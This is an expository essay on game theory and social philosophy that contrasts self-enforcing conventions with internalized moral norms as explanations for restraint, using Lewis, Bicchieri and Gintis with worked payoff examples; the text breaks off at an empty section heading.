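# Self-Enforcing Conventions and Internalized Moral Norms: Which Restraint Survives When Payoffs Change

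## Two reasons for holding back

People, companies and states sometimes hold back from something they could gain by doing. They may be following a self-enforcing convention, in which each party holds back because it expects the others to, without an outside enforcer, or an internalized moral norm, in which each holds back because it thinks the act is wrong. Both explanations have been given for why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The economist Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, called it "an established convention" that these weapons are different, while the political scientist Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, traced their non-use partly to a shared belief that using them is wrong.

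Both explanations fit the same eighty years of behaviour, but they predict different things once circumstances change. Suppose one state used a nuclear weapon and came out ahead. States that had held back only because everybody else did would no longer have a reason to, but states whose leaders thought nuclear use wrong still would. A new kind of warhead could also test the two explanations by making nuclear use more advantageous. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) ask how small, precise nuclear weapons would affect non-use. They compare a slightly different pair of explanations, fear of retaliation and moral constraint, and find that even within the moral one the forecast depends on what exactly people object to. Leaders who reject nuclear weapons on principle should also reject precise ones, but leaders who object only to killing civilians might accept a weapon that is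 expected to avoid it.

Working out such predictions takes a few ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Payoffs, best choices and equilibria

A *payoff* is what an outcome is worth to an actor, written as a number. If a commuter skips a crowded fast train to wait for a slow one with free seats, the slow journey has the higher payoff for them, say 3 against 2. The numbers need not stand for money. The philosopher Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, points out that we can't tell what a player will choose from a table of cash sums alone, because even a self-interested player may care about recognition or feeling good. Often only the order of the payoffs matters, but their size also matters when an actor is unsure what the others will do and has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss.

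An actor's *best choice* is the action that brings the highest payoff given what the others do. A shopper's best choice is the shortest queue, and which queue is shortest depends on where the other shoppers have gone.

An *equilibrium* (game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices from which no actor gains by departing alone. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, because a driver who moves to the left gets into a collision. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, because the definition only rules out gains from departing alone. In a group where nobody expects others to return favours, nobody does any, which confirms the expectation. No member gains by going first, even though all of them might gain by changing together.

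In a *coordination game*, the actors do best by fitting their choices to one another's, and they can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and can go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, and the payoffs don't favor one over the other, so each person's choice depends on where they expect the other to go. The actors' interests need not match perfectly. When a phone call drops, each caller would rather the other rang back and paid for the call, so the one who waits gets 2 and the one who rings gets 1. If both ring, the line is busy, and if both wait, nobody calls, so in either case each gets 0.

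In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the players' interests conflict more. The name comes from a story about two suspects interrogated separately, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a domestic version from the economist Robert Sugden. Two academics swap houses for a sabbatical, and each must decide whether to look after the other's house or take the easier option of leaving it in a mess. With the numbers Bicchieri uses for this game, both get 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careful, that one gets 0 and the other gets 4. A careless academic therefore gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other is careless. Because carelessness is the best choice in both cases, two messy houses are the only equilibrium, although both academics would prefer two tidy ones.

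A *repeated game* is the same game played again and again by the same actors, and repetition can keep the houses tidy. Suppose the academics swap every summer, and each looks after the other's house for as long as the other does the same. Someone who leaves a mess gets 4 that year. The other then leaves a mess too, and if both continue that way, the first gets 1 the next year. That makes 5 over two summers, compared with 6 for taking care, and the gap widens every summer after that. This works only if the academics care enough about later summers and there is no last summer that both know of in advance. In a known final swap, both would be careless because there would be no later swap in which the other could respond. Taking care in the swap before it would then make no difference to the final one, so both would be careless there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier swap, back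 to the first.

### The restraint game

Everything that follows uses one small game in which two actors each choose to restrain or deviate. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the actor whose choices label the rows, and the second is the payoff to the other.

| | Other restrains | Other deviates |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Deviate** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose a small town has only two bakers, and both close on Sundays. Each gets a day off and neither loses customers, which is worth 4 to each. A baker who opens alone takes the other's weekend trade but gives up the day off and pays Sunday wages, and ends up with 3. The one who stayed closed loses regulars and gets 0. If both open, they split a modest Sunday trade and neither gets any rest, so each gets 2.

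Staying closed is an equilibrium if both bakers do it, because a baker who opens alone drops from 4 to 3. Opening is also an equilibrium if both do it, because a baker who closes alone drops from 2 to 0. If one shop is open and the other closed, the situation is unstable because either baker would gain by switching. The closed baker would get 2 instead of 0 by opening, and the open baker would get 4 instead of 3 by closing. So the same two people, with the same tastes and costs, could settle into either habit and stay there, depending on what each expects the other to do.

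The 3 is the *temptation*, the payoff from breaking a restraint while the other player keeps it. Here it is lower than the 4 from mutual restraint, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the temptation is the highest payoff in the table. Nobody in the restraint game therefore wants to cheat a partner who is sure to hold back. But a baker who suspects that the other will open may open first, without any wish to take advantage, because restraint can yield 0 and deviating always yields at least 2.

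The restraint game resembles Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1 whatever the other does, and waiting alone for a stag brings 0. In the restraint game, however, the payoff from deviating depends on the other actor. An actor who deviates gets 3 if the other restrains and only 2 if the other also deviates. A baker who plans to open on Sunday would therefore want the other to stay closed, and would promise to close in order to bring that about. A bare promise is weak evidence of what a baker will do, since honest and dishonest bakers both have reason to make one.

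### Three kinds of rule, two questions

What keeps the bakers closed might be any of three things.

A *convention* is a regularity that each actor follows because it expects the others to, though another regularity would also have worked if everyone had followed it. A *social norm* is a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe that enough others follow it and think people should. A *moral norm* is a rule that a person follows because they believe it is right, whatever others do or expect. People acquire moral norms through *internalization*, the process by which a rule becomes a person's own motive, so that they feel guilty for breaking it even when nobody sees. A moral norm internalized this way can be called a *conviction* for short.

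Whether Sunday closing counts as a convention depends on the definition, because the alternative is so much worse. It does not count under the strict definition that the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1969. Lewis required the alternative to be a possible convention too, and a baker who opens does not want the other to open. The philosopher Seumas Miller used the stag hunt to argue that this requirement is too strict, since hunting stag looks like a convention even though hunting hare does not. The looser definition above is consistent with Miller's view, at least for the restraint game. Both bakers opening is a poor arrangement, but it would be just as self-enforcing as both closing.

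Two questions help to tell the three kinds of rule apart.

| Kind of rule | Would the actor still hold back if others stopped? | Would it still hold back if deviating paid more? |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | No | Only while restraint remains its best choice |
| Social norm | No, or not for long | Up to the point where the gain outweighs the wish to meet others' expectations |
| Moral norm | Yes | Depends on the person: up to some price, or at any price |

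The first question, from a thought experiment in *The Rules We Live By*, is whether a man who tells the truth out of habit would continue if he realised that people systematically lie. If he would stop because honesty now only put him at a disadvantage, then his honesty had always depended on expecting it from others, even though he had never noticed. Continuing would not be enough to show that he follows a moral norm. Bicchieri would go on brushing her teeth if most people stopped, because she finds it sanitary and likes the taste of mint, but brushing is not a moral norm. For a rule to be a moral norm, the person must also follow it because it is right.

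Guilt also doesn't show which of the two reasons a person has for holding back. People often feel guilty about breaking a social norm because they accept that others were entitled to expect better of them. According to Bicchieri, this guilt depends on those expectations, so someone whom everybody lies to will not feel bad about lying back.

The second question is whether a large enough gain would lead a person to break a moral norm. It is easy to confuse with the first, because writers on the subject tend to describe moral norms as "unconditional". Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, uses that word but adds that people do not always obey moral norms and may feel tempted to break them. She means that other people's conduct does not excuse breaking a moral norm. "I know nobody pays" is a reasonable defence for not paying dues, whereas "All my fellow soldiers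 did it" is no defence for killing prisoners. The word "unconditional" leaves open how much a person would have to gain before breaking the norm. A conviction is *priced* if a large enough gain outweighs it, and *absolute* if none does.

Whether a restraint survives a change in payoffs is a separate question from whether it survives a change in what other people do. A shopper who thinks battery farming is cruel may buy free-range eggs for years while all the neighbours buy the cheap ones, then give in when the price doubles. Her conviction doesn't depend on what others do, but a fairly small amount of money can overcome it. In a country that keeps right, hardly any sum would persuade a driver to take the left-hand lane into oncoming traffic. Yet she would switch sides without payment or regret if the whole country did, because her restraint depends on what other drivers do. Calling a restraint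 "strong" is therefore ambiguous unless we say which of the two changes it is supposed to withstand.

The rule itself does not fix the answers either. Bicchieri writes that "what makes something a social or a moral norm is our attitude toward ..." One of the two bakers may close on Sundays because the other does, and the other because she believes the Sabbath is holy. The two shops look the same from the street, and would continue to as long as neither baker opened and Sunday trade stayed thin. A long record of restraint is therefore weak evidence about the reasons behind it. Asking the bakers would help only a little, since they may not know how they would act if they thought about it, just as the habitual truth-teller did not know he was ready to become a liar until somebody made him think about it.

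Watching what people do when something changes is more informative, but changes in temptation tend to arrive together with changes in what people expect of each other. Suppose a summer festival fills the town with visitors every Sunday in July. Both bakers are more tempted to open, and each knows that the other is too. If one of them opens, she may have found the extra takings irresistible, or she may have expected her rival to open and wanted to avoid being the one left with 0. To tell the two apart, an observer needs a Sunday on which only one thing is different. The rival might open in an ordinary week, when there is no extra money to be made. Or the festival might come while the rival's oven is broken, so that the extra money is there but the rival is certain to stay closed.

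## How expectations keep a convention in place

The philosopher Hume (1740), in *Of the origin of justice and property*, explained why people leave one another's belongings alone by comparing them to two men rowing a boat. The rowers have to keep time with each other, though neither cares much what the rhythm is. Each adjusts his pace until their strokes match, without either having promised anything. Similarly, it is in my interest to leave your goods alone as long as you leave mine alone, and the same is true for you. According to Hume, the rule "acquires force by a slow progression" as people learn what happens when they break it and become confident that others have learned the same. He wrote that our "moderation and abstinence" rest only on that expectation.

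The rowers can feel each other's strokes, but people who have to choose at the same moment without contact need another way to guess what the others will do. Schelling asked people when and where they would go to meet a friend in New York on a given day if they could not arrange it beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Other places would have done just as well, but the station stands out, and each person could expect the other to notice that. Schelling called a choice that stands out in this way a *focal point*.

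Even a very slight cue can serve as a focal point. Guala's *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions* describes an experiment in which groups of three people sat at separate screens and picked a red or a blue button, earning tokens only if all three chose the same color. Of 141 participants, 93 began with red, the button on the left, where people tend to look first. After eight rounds, 94 were choosing red, and nearly everyone who had matched once went on matching.

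Past success can coordinate people as a focal point does. If two people met by luck yesterday and want to meet again today, each might return to the same spot hoping to find the other there. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), called this *precedent* and treated it as one more way for a choice to stand out. The precedent can even be fictional. If I once told you a story about people who got separated on the subway and found each other at Charles Street, and then we get separated, we might both go to Charles Street.

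Precedent can turn a coincidence into a habit. Suppose the two bakers both close one Sunday because they are guests at the same wedding. The next week, each remembers the closed shops and thinks the other may close again. If that expectation is strong enough, closing is the best choice, so both close. After two closed Sundays, each has more reason to expect a third. After a year, the habit would continue even if both had forgotten the wedding. Similarly, Lewis knew that Americans drive on the right, though he was not sure he could cite a single occasion on which he had seen them do so. Lepore and Stone suggest in *David Lewis on Convention* that people with no precedent to follow do whatever occurs to them, which works some of the time because they are alike.

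Some theorists think it matters less whether an option stands out. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used models of evolving populations to argue that conventions of meaning can arise simply because successful strategies spread, with chance deciding which one wins. However a convention began, people who have lived with it for a while expect it to continue.

A precedent helps only if people agree on what would count as repeating it. Suppose that yesterday I rang you, the line went dead, and I rang back. If you ring me today and the line goes dead, the precedent could mean that I should ring back, because I did last time, or that you should, because the original caller did. Lewis argues that a longer record usually settles such questions, since only one reading will fit all the past cases. A new kind of case can reopen them. If a market comes to town on a Sunday for the first time, one baker may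 think that they have been closing on Sundays, and the other that they have been closing on quiet days.

### Lewis's conditions

Lewis built his definition of convention around these expectations. He considered a situation that keeps coming up in some group, and called a regularity in the group's behaviour a convention if:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
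3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as at least all but one do;
5. some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have had the same support if people had been following that instead.

He later relaxed "everyone" to "almost everyone".

A convention requires that people want one another to conform, which is more than an equilibrium requires. An American driver wants to keep right and wants every other driver to keep right too. Two bakers who both stay closed also meet this requirement, since either one's payoff would drop from 4 to 0 if the other opened. They fail the requirement that a convention have an alternative, a requirement Miller thought too strict.

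People can follow a convention without knowing that there is an alternative. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional because they could have learned another with about the same effort and used it for the same purposes. If he is right, people may sincerely describe a convention as the only proper way to behave.

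Lewis added that all five conditions must be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. This is why telling people something they already know can make a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a waiter who says "It was my fault" to a guest who already knows this. Afterward, she also knows that he knows.

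Such knowledge matters to the bakers because each one's choice depends on what she or he thinks the other expects. Suppose both intend to close this Sunday, but the first baker hears that the second has been told, wrongly, that she ordered extra flour for the weekend. She still wants to close, and as far as she knows, so does he. But he may now expect her to open and do the same to protect himself, so she has a reason to open too. A false rumour about what one baker believes could end a restraint that both wanted to keep.

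Lewis thought that we rarely have expectations beyond about the fourth level, and that ordinary experience usually supplies the simpler ones directly, without a long chain of such guesses. He thought agreement so effective for the same reason. When two people make an appointment face to face, each sees what the other intends, and each sees that the other sees this too. They need not promise anything, because once each expects the other to turn up, both want to go. Agreement is harder for the bakers, because a bare promise to close is weak evidence that a baker will do so.

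### How confident an actor has to be

Nobody is completely certain what another person will do. Lewis pointed out that an actor therefore has to weigh what they gain by doing their part if the others do theirs against what they lose if the others don't. With two actors, this comparison depends on four payoffs.

| Payoff to the actor | Other restrains | Other deviates |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | a | b |
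| **Deviate** | c | d |

Let p be the probability, as the actor sees it, that the other restrains. Restraint brings a with probability p and b otherwise, so on average it is worth pa + (1 − p)b. Deviating is worth pc + (1 − p)d. Restraint is at least as good when

pa + (1 − p)b ≥ pc + (1 − p)d.

Moving the terms with p to one side and the rest to the other gives p(a − c) ≥ (1 − p)(d − b). If a is larger than c and d is larger than b, solving for p gives

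p ≥ (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

The right-hand side is the *required confidence*, the lowest probability of the other's restraint at which restraint is still the actor's best choice. By choosing restraint over deviation, an actor loses d − b if the other deviates and gains a − c if the other also shows restraint.

For the bakers, a is 4, b is 0, c is 3 and d is 2, so the required confidence is 2/(1 + 2), or 2/3. A baker who is 80% sure that her rival will close gets 3.2 on average by closing and 2.8 by opening, so she closes. At 60%, the averages are 2.4 and 2.6, so she opens, even though she would still prefer both shops to close. Her opening then gives her rival a reason to be less sure of her, so once confidence falls below 2/3, expectations can undo the convention in the same way that they built it.

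The confidence a person needs that the other will do their part varies a great deal from game to game. If matching brings 1 and failing to match brings 0, it is one half. In another game, from Lewis, doing one's part brings 3 if the other does the same and −26 if not, while the safe choice brings 0 or 1. The required confidence is then 0.9, so somebody who is only 80% sure should play safe.

Confidence is harder to reach when restraint has to be unanimous. In another of Lewis's examples, a millionaire offers to divide his fortune equally among a thousand men if each sends him $10, but if even one fails to pay, he keeps whatever the others sent. Lewis says he would keep his $10. If the fortune were $1 million, each share would be $1,000, so a 1% chance that everyone else would pay would be enough to justify sending the money. But a man who was 99% sure of each of the other 999, and treated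 their choices as independent, would put the chance that all of them pay at only about 1 in 23,000.

### When breaking the rule pays

People can be confident that others will hold back only if mutual restraint gives each of them a higher payoff than breaking it alone. Often it doesn't, because what they are leaving alone is worth most to a person when everyone else leaves it alone too. Suppose two fishing-boat owners both stay out of a bay where fish spawn. If one of them goes in, he has the whole bay to himself. Each owner gets 3 if both stay out (R, the payoff from mutual restraint) and 1 if both fish (P). If only one fishes, he gets 5 (T, the temptation) and the other gets 0.

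These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so fishing is the best choice whatever the other owner does. More trust would not help, since an owner who is certain that the other will not fish has the most to gain by fishing. Lewis's account does not cover such cases, because neither owner needs to form an expectation about the other.

Repetition can make restraint self-enforcing here, as it did for the academics who swap houses. Its effect depends on the *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's payoff counts today. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 now. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the interaction will end before next year.

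Suppose each owner stays out of the bay for as long as the other does, and fishes there every year after the first breach. An owner who keeps to this gets R every year, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

An owner who breaks the rule gets T this year and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Staying out is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

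δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers above, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A breach gains the owner 2 this year but loses him 2 in every later year. When δ is 0.5, those later losses count today as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2.

Even when δ is high enough, each owner has to trust the other. If one expects the other to fish every year regardless, he does best to fish every year too. Suppose the owners choose once and for all between the conditional rule and fishing every year. With δ at 0.6, the payoffs over the whole future are as follows.

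| | Other restrains until the other breaks the rule | Other always fishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain until the other breaks the rule** | 7.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 6.5 |
| **Always fish** | 6.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

The payoffs are ranked in the same order as the bakers'. Repetition has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a restraint game, so the formula for required confidence now applies and gives one half. With δ at 0.9, the required confidence falls to about 6%, because an owner risks losing only one season's fishing if let down but gains for years if the partner is reliable.

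The economist Robert Sugden counts arrangements like this as conventions and calls them conventions of reciprocity. In his more forgiving version, a player who is let down retaliates for a set number of rounds and then cooperates again, and a player who breaks the rule by mistake accepts the retaliation without hitting back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis's definition excludes such arrangements, and that Sugden could include them mainly by dropping the condition that everyone prefers everyone to conform.

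The condition on δ assumes that the owners don't both know in advance which season will be the last. If they did, restraint would unravel backwards from that season, as it did with the house swaps. The condition also assumes that the injured owner can retaliate, which he couldn't do if one season in the bay earned the other owner enough to buy his boat. Finally, it assumes that each owner can find out what the other did.

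This need for information becomes more demanding in a larger group, as the economist Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, shows with a model of people who help one another. In each period one person needs help and another can give it. Helping costs the giver c and benefits the other person by b, which is larger. Whoever was in need then becomes the next giver and meets somebody new. A giver who refuses a person in good standing loses their own good standing for the rest of the game, and with it any claim to help. If everybody can see what everybody has done, helping is an equilibrium as long as

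δ > c/(c + q(b − c)),

where q is the chance that a person who is waiting will be the next one in need. If help costs 1 and is worth 3, and q is one half, δ must be above 0.5.

Suppose a giver can see only whether the recipient helped last time. Alice meets Bob, who refused to help Carole. Bob may have been selfish, or he may have been punishing Carole for refusing Donald. Alice cannot tell, so she has to treat the two cases alike. Bob then gains nothing by making his choice depend on how Carole behaved, so Carole had nothing to lose by refusing Donald. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, so the rule of helping whoever is in good standing collapses. It still collapses if givers can see the last two actions, or the last twenty.

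### Norms as signals

Gintis argues more broadly that a social norm coordinates people the way traffic lights do. When two drivers meet at a crossing without lights, each may stop and wait for the other. With lights, a driver who sees "Go" expects the driver on the other road to see "Stop", so she does best to drive on. The other driver expects her to come through, so he does best to wait. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each actor does best by following a shared signal as long as the others follow it too. Gintis compares the norm to a choreographer who gives every dancer a part.

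The signal can be a fact that everyone can observe, such as who arrived first. Suppose two people both want a piece of land worth 2, and losing a fight over it costs 4. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning and an average payoff of −1. If neither fights, each can expect 1. When nothing distinguishes the two, the only equilibrium in which both behave alike has each fighting half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5. Now suppose they follow a rule that the first to arrive fights and the newcomer gives way. The newcomer retreats because retreating brings 0 and fighting would bring −1. The first arrival stands firm because the newcomer will retreat. If each comes first half the time, both average 1, twice as much as before. Neither has to respect property for the rule to hold.

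A signal can coordinate people only if they agree on what it means. Gintis says rational people with fundamental disagreements about how their society works "do not dance to a choreographer's instructions." The signal must also reflect everything that affects a person's choice, and this is where he thinks self-interest stops being enough.

Gintis gives the example of a police force in which officers are supposed to report every offender they catch. Suppose an officer gets a reward worth 10 for filing a report, and the work costs her 4, so she files. Then a suspect offers her a bribe, which raises the cost of filing to 50, including the bribe she would give up. Nobody else knows about the offer, so nobody can raise the reward to match it. She will file only if breaking the rule would trouble her by more than 40, her net loss from filing. Gintis concludes that when people have private reasons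 to break a norm, it survives only if they are willing to follow it at a loss to themselves, and only if that willingness exceeds the largest private gain from breaking it. If the officer's honesty is worth 45 to her, she turns down this bribe, but she would take one that raised the cost of filing to 60.

In the helping model, Gintis finds an equilibrium in which givers always help those who helped last time, and sometimes help those who did not, just often enough that helping and refusing yield the same payoff. A purely self-interested giver then has no reason either to follow the rule or to break it. Even a slight preference for following the rule would be enough to make the giver follow it, unless the giver also had friends to favour or enemies to punish.

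### Whether a convention obliges anyone

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that obligation is part of convention itself and that Lewis left it out. In her view, as Guala describes it, a convention comes from a kind of tacit agreement that creates a *joint commitment*, from which no member of the group can withdraw alone. This would explain why people who break a convention feel that they owe the others an excuse. *Convention for One* (O'Connor 2026) quotes Gilbert's definition of a convention as "a group fiat" about how to act in certain situations.

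Gilbert's and Lewis's definitions of convention differ on some simple cases. Sending a thank-you note after a dinner party could still be a convention by Gilbert's definition in a circle where hardly anybody sends one any more, but not by Lewis's, because people no longer conform. Gilbert also imagines a community where everyone has tea at four but nobody minds an invitation for five, and she says they have no convention about teatime. Guala doubts that we have clear intuitions about such stories and thinks experiments are a better test.

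If payoffs change so that a person could gain by breaking a convention, Gilbert's account implies that the person is still committed to the others, while on Lewis's account the person may have lost the main reason to conform.

Lewis answered the charge that he ignored obligation by arguing that conventions "may be a species of norms". A person who follows a convention has reason to believe that conforming suits their own preferences and those of the others, who reasonably expect it. Other things being equal, people ought to do what suits both, and those who don't can expect reproach or distrust. For example, a baker who opens alone leaves both herself and her rival worse off, so he has good reason to complain.

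Guala points out that neither reason comes from the convention. One is ordinary prudence, and the other is a general principle against harming people. Gilbert replies that Lewis has shown only that conventions tend to become norms, so there could still be a convention that obliges nobody. Her reply seems right as a matter of definition, but it barely weakens Lewis's explanation of why conventions last, because the bakers can keep their Sundays free whether or not either feels obliged to.

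Lewis's argument is weaker when someone can gain by breaking the rule. If the boat owners will never meet again, an owner who could get 5 instead of 3 by entering the bay no longer has a prudent reason to stay out. His only remaining reason is that the other owner is relying on him, which is a moral reason that a purely self-interested owner would ignore.

Amadae (2011), in *Normativity and Instrumentalism in David Lewis' Convention*, finds the same gap in Lewis's treatment of truthfulness. Lewis held that speakers of a language follow a convention of telling the truth in it, and that everyone prefers this to a Babel in which nobody can rely on what anybody says. But he accepted that a person might occasionally do better by lying, and that in such cases an obligation of fair play would be the only reason to be truthful. He derived this obligation from everyone's preference for general truthfulness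 over Babel. Amadae objects that it does not follow, because someone can want to live among honest people and still want to tell them a lie that benefits the liar.

Lewis had two ways to soften the problem. He said that such cases are exceptional, and that a person who tells the truth against their own preferences is not then conforming to a convention. He also counted any obligation a person accepts as part of their preferences, so an honest speaker's payoffs already include their dislike of lying. But counting the obligation as a preference doesn't explain why anyone would accept it, so Amadae's objection stands.

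Later theorists mostly looked for an explanation that didn't rely on the obligation. They modelled the social contract as a prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat with no known end, so each complies now for the sake of later rounds. Amadae remarks that these models tend to describe groups as small as two people, whereas Lewis wanted to explain whole societies. Two boat owners can watch the same bay, but people in a large society are more often in Alice's position, knowing that Bob refused somebody but not whether he had a good reason.

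## Social norms: restraint that depends on others' conduct and approval

Two boat owners who will never meet again have no selfish reason to stay out of the bay where fish spawn, yet people often hold back in such situations. Motorists, for example, tip at a roadside diner they will probably never visit again. *The Rules We Live By* gives a reason to doubt that they do this out of conviction. The same people may leave no tip in a foreign country, even where the bill doesn't include service. Someone who thought it wrong not to tip would presumably tip there too. The tippers' idea of what other customers do and what waiters expect is different abroad, so tipping looks more like a social norm.

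The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 1977 that prisoner's dilemmas tend to generate norms that solve them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), she held that a norm backed by sanctions lets people reach the outcome they all prefer to mutual cheating. Bicchieri built on this idea, arguing that a norm changes the payoffs as its followers see them, which turns the dilemma into a coordination game.

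If the boat owners care only about their catch, their payoffs are as follows.

| | Other stays out | Other fishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Fish** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose both owners follow a norm against fishing in the bay, and that fishing there while the other stays out bothers an owner as much as losing 3 would.

| | Other stays out | Other fishes |
|---|---|---|
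| **Stay out** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Fish** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Fishing used to be the best choice whatever the other owner did, but now it is best only if the other fishes too. The payoffs are in the same order as the bakers', and the required confidence is one half. The norm turns this dilemma into a restraint game within a single season, whereas repetition did so by adding later seasons in which a cheat would lose out.

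The second table applies only to owners who care about the norm. Other owners still face the first table, and they will fish. An owner who follows the norm therefore has to judge how likely the other owner is to care about it too, and he may change his mind when he sees what the other does. Bicchieri thinks this explains why, in experiments that repeat such games, many people often cooperate at first but cooperation falls steeply once some players defect.

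### Two expectations

In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri calls the belief that enough others follow a rule an *empirical expectation*, and the belief that enough others think people ought to follow it a *normative expectation*. Some people prefer to follow the rule only if they also believe that others might punish a breach. How many people count as "enough" varies from person to person. A social norm exists in a group if enough members know the rule and would prefer to follow it given these expectations.

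A convention needs only the empirical expectation, because someone who expects others to follow it does best by following it too. The boat owner gains most by fishing when the other owner stays out, so he also needs some reason to care what the other owner thinks he should do. He might fear punishment, want to please people, or find their expectation reasonable. Only the last reason would keep him out of the bay on a night when nobody could find out.

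A normative expectation is not enough by itself either. *Norms of Cooperation* (Bicchieri, 1990) gives the example of a stranger who lies constantly after arriving in a community with a strict norm of telling the truth. The community treats him with hostility or shuts him out. If a large group of liars arrived instead, the norm would probably disappear, because its strength depends on nearly everyone following it.

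People can misjudge what others think, and such mistakes can preserve a norm that most people dislike. In the early 1970s, researchers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Bicchieri gives the example of women who would rather not wear a veil but believe everyone expects them to, because they take other women's veils as a sign of religious conviction. She also suspects that norms about private behaviour last longer than others because nobody sees how often people break them, and that these norms may decay very quickly once people find out.

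A norm can also lead people to avoid situations in which it applies. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving when he studied them, repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay. They also hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share the meat. Because they did not openly break the norms of sharing and returning favours, an observer who only counted violations would have thought those norms were still strong.

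People usually don't check their expectations before acting. Bicchieri describes learned norms as "default rules" that people apply automatically to familiar situations until conforming becomes clearly too burdensome. Someone used to honest colleagues may therefore stay honest for a while among dishonest ones, and during that time the social norm looks like a conviction.

### What a breach costs the person who commits it

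*The Rules We Live By* also gives a formula for how a norm changes a person's payoffs. In a simplified form, it is

U = m − kL.

Here m is the material payoff, such as money or fish, and L is the largest loss a breach causes to anyone other than the person who commits it. The number k, which is zero or more, measures how sensitive the person is to the norm. Someone with k = 0 cares only about the material payoff.

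If one baker opens while the other is closed, the closed one gets 0 instead of 4, so L is 4. A baker whose k is 0.25 therefore loses 1 by opening, and her temptation falls from 3 to 2. If both open, neither is taking advantage of somebody who kept to the norm, so there is no penalty and each still gets 2. The required confidence falls from 2/3 to

(2 − 0) / ((4 − 2) + (2 − 0)) = 1/2.

A baker who is 60% sure that her rival will close does best to open if there is no norm. With the norm, she closes, because closing brings her an average payoff of 2.4 and opening brings 2.

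This calculation counts only the violator's guilt. Bicchieri's full formula also subtracts kL from the victim's payoff, because a person who is sensitive to a norm also dislikes being the victim of a breach. A baker who closes while her rival opens then gets −1 instead of 0, and the required confidence is 3/5. Resentment therefore offsets part of the reduction in required confidence that guilt produces, as the figures for different values of k show.

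| Sensitivity (k) | Guilt only | Guilt and resentment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Very large | Close to 0 | Just above 0.50 |

If people felt only guilt, a strong enough norm would make them hold back even with very little evidence that others would. But if the people who care most about a norm also most hate being cheated, they will hold back only if they think the other person is more likely than not to do the same.

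The penalty grows with the harm. If the closed baker stood to lose 8 instead of 4, a rival with the same k would feel twice as much guilt about opening. A breach that harmed nobody would carry no penalty. The formula therefore fits norms against cheating or polluting better than norms about dress. Bicchieri imagines a motorcycle club whose members all wear a red bandanna and would take offence at a member who didn't. His bare head does them no material harm, so under the formula he has no reason to wear the bandanna.

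The formula also counts only the largest individual loss, so taking 1 from each of a hundred people carries the same penalty as taking 1 from a single person. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, set out a newer version that adds up the losses instead, measuring each against what the victim could have expected to get if people had followed the rule.

The newer version also removes the penalty if the violator did not expect the others to follow any rule. Suppose a baker expects her rival to open, opens herself, and then finds his shop closed. Under the original formula she incurs the penalty, because she has in fact harmed somebody who held back. Under the newer one she does not, so her temptation is 3 again and the required confidence is back at 2/3. The norm therefore stops supporting restraint once a person no longer expects others to follow it, which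 is when restraint most needs support.

People may also disagree about which norm applies. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a 2010 experiment by Xiao and Bicchieri in which an investor could send money to a trustee, who could then send some back. When both started with the same amount, most trustees returned something, which both repaid a favour and made the two more equal. When the investor started with twice as much, the trustee could make them equal only by keeping everything, and most kept it all. In a later study, people with no stake in the game also thought equality more appropriate than repayment in the unequal case. The trustees were therefore following a norm that others shared, but they also earned more by following it than by repaying the investor.

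### Seeing others and being seen

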